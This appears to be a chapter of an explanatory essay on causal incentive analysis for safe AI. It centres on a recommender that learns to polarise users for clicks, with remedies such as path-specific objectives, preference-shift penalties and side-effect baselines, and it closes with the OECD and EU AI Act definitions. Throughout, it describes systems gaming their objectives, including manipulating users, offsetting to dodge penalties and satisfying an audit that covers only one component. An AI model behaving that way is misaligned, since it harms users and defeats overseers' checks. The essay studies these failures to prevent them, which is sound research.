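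*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a similar incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict. A learner that optimizes only its immediate score may never discover this incentive. But an outer training loop can expose it, for example by repeatedly replacing the worst of several recommenders with copies of the best. Krueger and colleagues look for such incentives in environments simple enough that a learner will certainly act on any incentive its training reveals. In a realistic environment, a learner might behave well only because it had too little training to do otherwise.

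One remedy is to score the forecasts only on posts that another system chose. The objective is still defined only in terms of accuracy, but the reason for the change is causal, because the change stops the machine from affecting the clicks that determine its score.

The input-output rule is by far the easiest to check, because an auditor with the logs needs no theory of what goes on in users' minds. However, it permits one provocative post in five, and in the example a single such post is enough to change the user's opinions. The same output can also affect people differently. In the song experiment, people tended to move against the system's recommendations when it was right only 20% of the time.

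The company could instead restrict the inputs, for instance by hiding users' political opinions from the recommender, but other inputs may carry the same information. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts applicants' university grades. If race affects which high school people attend, and the program is given each applicant's high school, the most accurate version will respond to race even when race is not an input. Removing high school from the inputs solves this problem. The rule "do not use the high school" contains no causal terms, but whoever wrote it needed to know which variables affect which.

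A limit on influence refers directly to opinions. Limiting what the recommender *could* do to them, which is roughly what empowerment measures, would be too strict, because any recommender that people pay attention to could change somebody's mind. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, limit what it actually does. They train a model of users on past interactions and simulate how preferences would evolve under a new recommender before anyone deploys it. They then penalise departures from "safe shifts", which are changes that the designer trusts:

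penalty = Σ (engagement given the changed preferences − engagement given the safe preferences)

Both terms concern the posts that the user actually chose. If we measure engagement by the probability of a click and treat the original opinions as safe, two provocative posts incur a penalty of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and two balanced ones incur none. The designer also has to choose the penalty's weight. At any weight below 0.5, polarising the user still gives the higher score, because at 0.5 the provocative posts score 1.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, the same as the balanced ones.

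In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained for long-term engagement did 35% worse on their measure than one that considered only the next click. The next-click recommender did 40% worse than one trained with a penalty on preference shifts. So a recommender can shift preferences considerably without planning ahead. The penalty applies to these unplanned shifts, but also to shifts users might welcome, such as a new interest in astronomy. Carroll and colleagues accept this because no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete.

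### Removing the incentive to change opinions

The causal wording concerns why the recommender chooses its posts. *Agent Incentives* makes this precise with *causal influence diagrams*, causal graphs that mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if a hypothetical choice of its effect on that variable, made separately from all its other effects, would matter to its utility whichever optimal policy it follows.

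A diagram allows such an incentive if and only if it contains a path from the decision through the variable to the utility. As *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) puts it, the system must have both the ability and a motive to influence the variable. A recommender might benefit from control over the opinions users had before they joined, but it can't affect them. Mr Jones can affect the mud on his path, but the mud makes no difference to his goal. The opinions users form after reading the recommended posts meet both conditions.

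A record of what each policy leads to, however complete, can't replace the diagram. Suppose provocative posts always change opinions and always get clicks. The changed opinions might lead to the clicks, or the posts might produce both effects separately. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* shows that two such models can give identical probabilities under every policy, even though the recommender has an incentive to control opinions only in the first. To tell them apart, someone would have to change opinions by some means other than the posts and see whether the clicks changed. This is a strong argument for causal vocabulary, because the company's requirement is about the difference between these two models.

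*Agent Incentives* proposes rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. Changing a user's opinions then has no effect on the reward. The diagram contains no path to the reward through opinions, and by the paper's analysis the design gives no incentive to shape them.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues later showed that the verdict depends on how the user model was trained. Companies commonly train such models on users' past behaviour. Some of those users clicked on a provocative post because earlier posts had changed their opinions, so the model learns to predict this effect. A model trained on posts that users saw one at a time does not learn to predict it. The table shows both models' predictions for the example.

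| Posts | Real clicks | Predicted from users' histories | Predicted from posts offered singly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two balanced | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Two provocative | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The recommender will still polarise users if it uses the model trained on histories, but not if it uses the other model. The influence diagram is the same for both, because the posts and a model of the user's initial opinions determine the predicted clicks. Only the mechanised causal graph shows the difference. With the model trained on histories, how opinions respond to posts affects how the model predicts clicks, which affects the recommender's policy. If opinions responded differently, the recommender would choose different posts, so by Kenton and colleagues' criterion it is influencing users in a goal-directed way.

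*Agent Incentives* did warn that the model must predict what the *original* user would click on, and it suggested training on posts offered individually. Kenton and colleagues therefore object mainly to the diagram, which looks the same whether or not the designer follows this advice. They conclude that this kind of analysis can be trusted only if no mechanisms other than decision rules depend on other mechanisms. An auditor would then have to find out where the training data came from as well as what the recommender is rewarded for.

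### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the idea behind the predicted-clicks design into a general method. They call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to say what its value should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. Political opinions are an example, since few people would want a company to write down the correct ones. A *path-specific objective* rewards a machine for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part. For the recommender, the method has three steps:

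1. Choose a default behaviour, such as recommending posts at random.
2. Estimate how opinions would develop under the default.
3. Score each possible action by the reward it would earn if opinions developed in that way and everything else responded normally.

If we hold opinions at their starting values, which Farquhar and colleagues allow as an approximation, two provocative posts score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, so the recommender chooses the balanced posts, which score 1.2.

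Farquhar and colleagues also give an example of a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the robot could push them into a river. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes the person in and takes the short way. Under the path-specific objective, the robot evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way round.

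If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues say we often want this, because the robot still responds to changes it had no incentive to cause. But the objective also gives it no incentive to pull the person out.

In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. The drift continued because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them. The method makes a machine safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning unlikely to go wrong when nobody is trying to change it. A recommender with no incentive to radicalise users will still radicalise them if the posts they find most interesting happen to have that effect.

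*Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) contrasts path-specific objectives with limits on influence, which it calls impact measures. It summarises an impact measure as the instruction "(Try to) avoid change" and a path-specific objective as "Don't try to change". A company worried about manipulation needs a path-specific objective, while one worried about radicalisation, whether or not the recommender benefits from it, needs an impact measure.

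The path-specific score is also harder to verify than a limit on influence. It depends on what users would click on after reading one set of posts if they had the opinions that another set would have given them, and no user can be put in both situations. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator can determine such effects over more than one time step, but experiments can't without further assumptions. Someone also has to draw the causal graph and decide which parts of the world are delicate, which they describe as a complicated ethical decision.

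### An aim that neither part has

The actor in an actor-critic system only follows the critic's predictions of reward, so a modeller might treat the critic as the only agent. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used this case to question incentive analysis, and Kenton and colleagues explain what goes wrong.

In the modeller's diagram, the critic's ratings have no effect on the actor's choice, because the critic shapes the actor's policy during training and not within a single episode. So no path leads from the critic's decision through the state of the world or the reward to the critic's utility, which is the accuracy of its predictions. The analysis therefore implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, even though such systems are built to influence both.

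Suppose the company builds its recommender this way, with a critic that forecasts clicks and an actor that picks posts. An auditor who examined each part separately would find a critic that optimises only for accuracy and an actor that follows its forecasts. Neither part gets any reward for changing opinions, but the critic will correctly forecast 1.4 clicks for the provocative posts and the actor will choose them. A system that polarises its users can therefore satisfy a specification that covers only the forecaster.

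The correct diagram has two agents, but the test for instrumental control incentives applies only to single agents. Kenton and colleagues say that a version for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. The simpler one-agent diagram is more useful to an auditor here because it gives the expected answer, an incentive to control both the state and the reward.

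### What would have happened anyway

Machines that move objects raise a similar problem, because a designer can't list everything they should leave alone. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues subtract from the task reward a penalty that depends on how far the world departs from a *baseline*, a state chosen for comparison.

Suppose a child is playing near a vase, which will break with probability 0.80 if a cleaning robot does nothing and 0.85 if the robot does its job. If a broken vase carries a penalty of 1, penalizing the outcome gives the robot an expected penalty of 0.85 for doing its job. A counterfactual penalty gives it 0.05, the difference it makes to the probability that the vase breaks.

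If the robot can only work or stay idle, both penalties lead to the same choice. The outcome penalty is 0.80 even when the robot stays idle, so working adds 0.05 under either penalty. The baseline matters once the robot has other options. Suppose a broken vase loses 10 points, cleaning earns 3, and the robot could instead stand guard and reduce the probability of breakage to 0.10.

| What the robot does | Chance that the vase breaks | Score with outcome penalty | Score with counterfactual penalty |
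|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | −8.0 | 0 |
| Cleans | 0.85 | −5.5 | 2.5 |
| Guards the vase | 0.10 | −1.0 | 0 |

With the outcome penalty, the robot abandons the cleaning to guard the vase. With the counterfactual penalty, it cleans. (The last column charges only for making breakage more likely. A penalty on any change at all would charge the robot 7 points for guarding the vase.)

Guarding a vase might be welcome, but some other interference isn't. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, the robot took the sushi off the belt because the customer eating it would be irreversible.

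The 0.80 in the vase example must be the probability that the vase would break if someone kept the robot idle, P(broken | do(idle)). The household's records could give a different figure. If the owners run the robot only when the child is at school, the vase will break more often on idle days because the child is home. Krakovna and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein that defines the baseline by conditioning on the machine never having been turned on. Conditioning this way gives the right figure only if whatever determines whether the machine is turned on has no other connection with the vase.

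Comparing the world with one in which the machine did nothing stops the machine from taking the sushi but introduces other faults. In another of their simulations, Krakovna and colleagues reward a robot for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a departure from that baseline. After collecting its reward, the robot puts the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties, a behavior they call *offsetting*.

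They prevent it by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. The comparison then has to extend into the future. Otherwise a robot could put a vase on the belt without penalty, because by the time the vase broke, the breakage would be part of the baseline.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that offsetting is sometimes desirable. For example, a robot leaving for the shops opens the front door, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty.

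They describe two further faults. Doing nothing isn't always safe, since a self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. And in a chaotic environment, almost any action changes many things, such as the details of next month's weather. A heavy penalty may then stop the machine from doing anything, while a lighter one may fail to prevent serious harm. Lindner and colleagues add that this problem gets worse as machines get better at predicting the consequences of their actions.

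Even "doing nothing" is hard to define for a recommender, which could show an empty page, random posts or the most recent ones. Carroll and colleagues consider using people's initial preferences as a very crude baseline. Like the starting state in the sushi restaurant, this baseline would give the recommender an incentive to stop people from changing their minds on their own. Carroll and colleagues prefer to estimate how preferences would shift under random recommendations, but those influence people too. An experiment can measure how far a feed moves opinions from a given baseline, but the company still has to decide which baseline is acceptable.

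### How the law describes an AI system

The best-known legal definitions of AI don't mention cause. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definition many countries use, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues explicit or implicit objectives and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence physical or virtual environments. Its member countries approved this revised definition in November 2023 (OECD, 2024).

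Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act uses almost the same words as the OECD definition. The main difference is that the Act includes autonomy and adaptiveness in the definition itself, while the OECD says in a separate sentence that AI systems vary in both. The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how the European Commission understands these terms, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret them authoritatively.

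| Term | What the Commission takes it to mean | Does every AI system need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Some independence from human involvement | Yes |
| Adaptiveness | Learning that changes the system's behaviour during use | No |
| Objectives | Goals that developers state, or that one can deduce from behaviour or the system's assumptions | Yes |
| Inference | Deriving outputs from inputs, or deriving models from data or encoded knowledge | Yes |

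A machine can be autonomous in this sense even if it is predictable and its actions don't originate within it. A program that waits for someone to type in its input qualifies, as long as nobody controls or exactly specifies its output. Adaptiveness means that the same input may later produce a different output, whereas Kenton and colleagues ask whether a policy would change if its consequences changed. Deducing implicit objectives from behaviour is close to what Dennett called the intentional stance.

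The Act's definition therefore classifies some of the earlier test cases differently from Kenton and colleagues' definition. A Go policy that no longer learns isn't an agent by itself on their definition, but it counts as an AI system under the Act because it came from machine learning and adaptiveness is optional. The European Commission also says that a system needn't have every element of the definition during both development and use. An ordinary thermostat influences its surroundings but falls outside the Act's definition because people alone wrote its rule.

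"Influence" must have its ordinary causal meaning here, but the definition only requires that outputs *can* influence something, so nobody has to measure the influence or compare it with a baseline. A recommender would qualify under any of the company's four requirements. That breadth is acceptable in a definition meant to settle which machines the law covers.

The guidelines address the company's problem more directly when they distinguish a system's objectives from its *intended purpose*, the use its provider intends for it. The recommender's objective might be clicks, while its intended purpose is to offer people what they want. This distinction helps identify the problem, but it doesn't specify which ways of getting clicks the company should forbid.

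The Act does use causal language where it regulates conduct. Article 5 prohibits certain manipulative techniques that cause people to take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, if significant harm results or is reasonably likely. To apply this article to a recommender, a court would have to ask what users would have decided without the manipulation.
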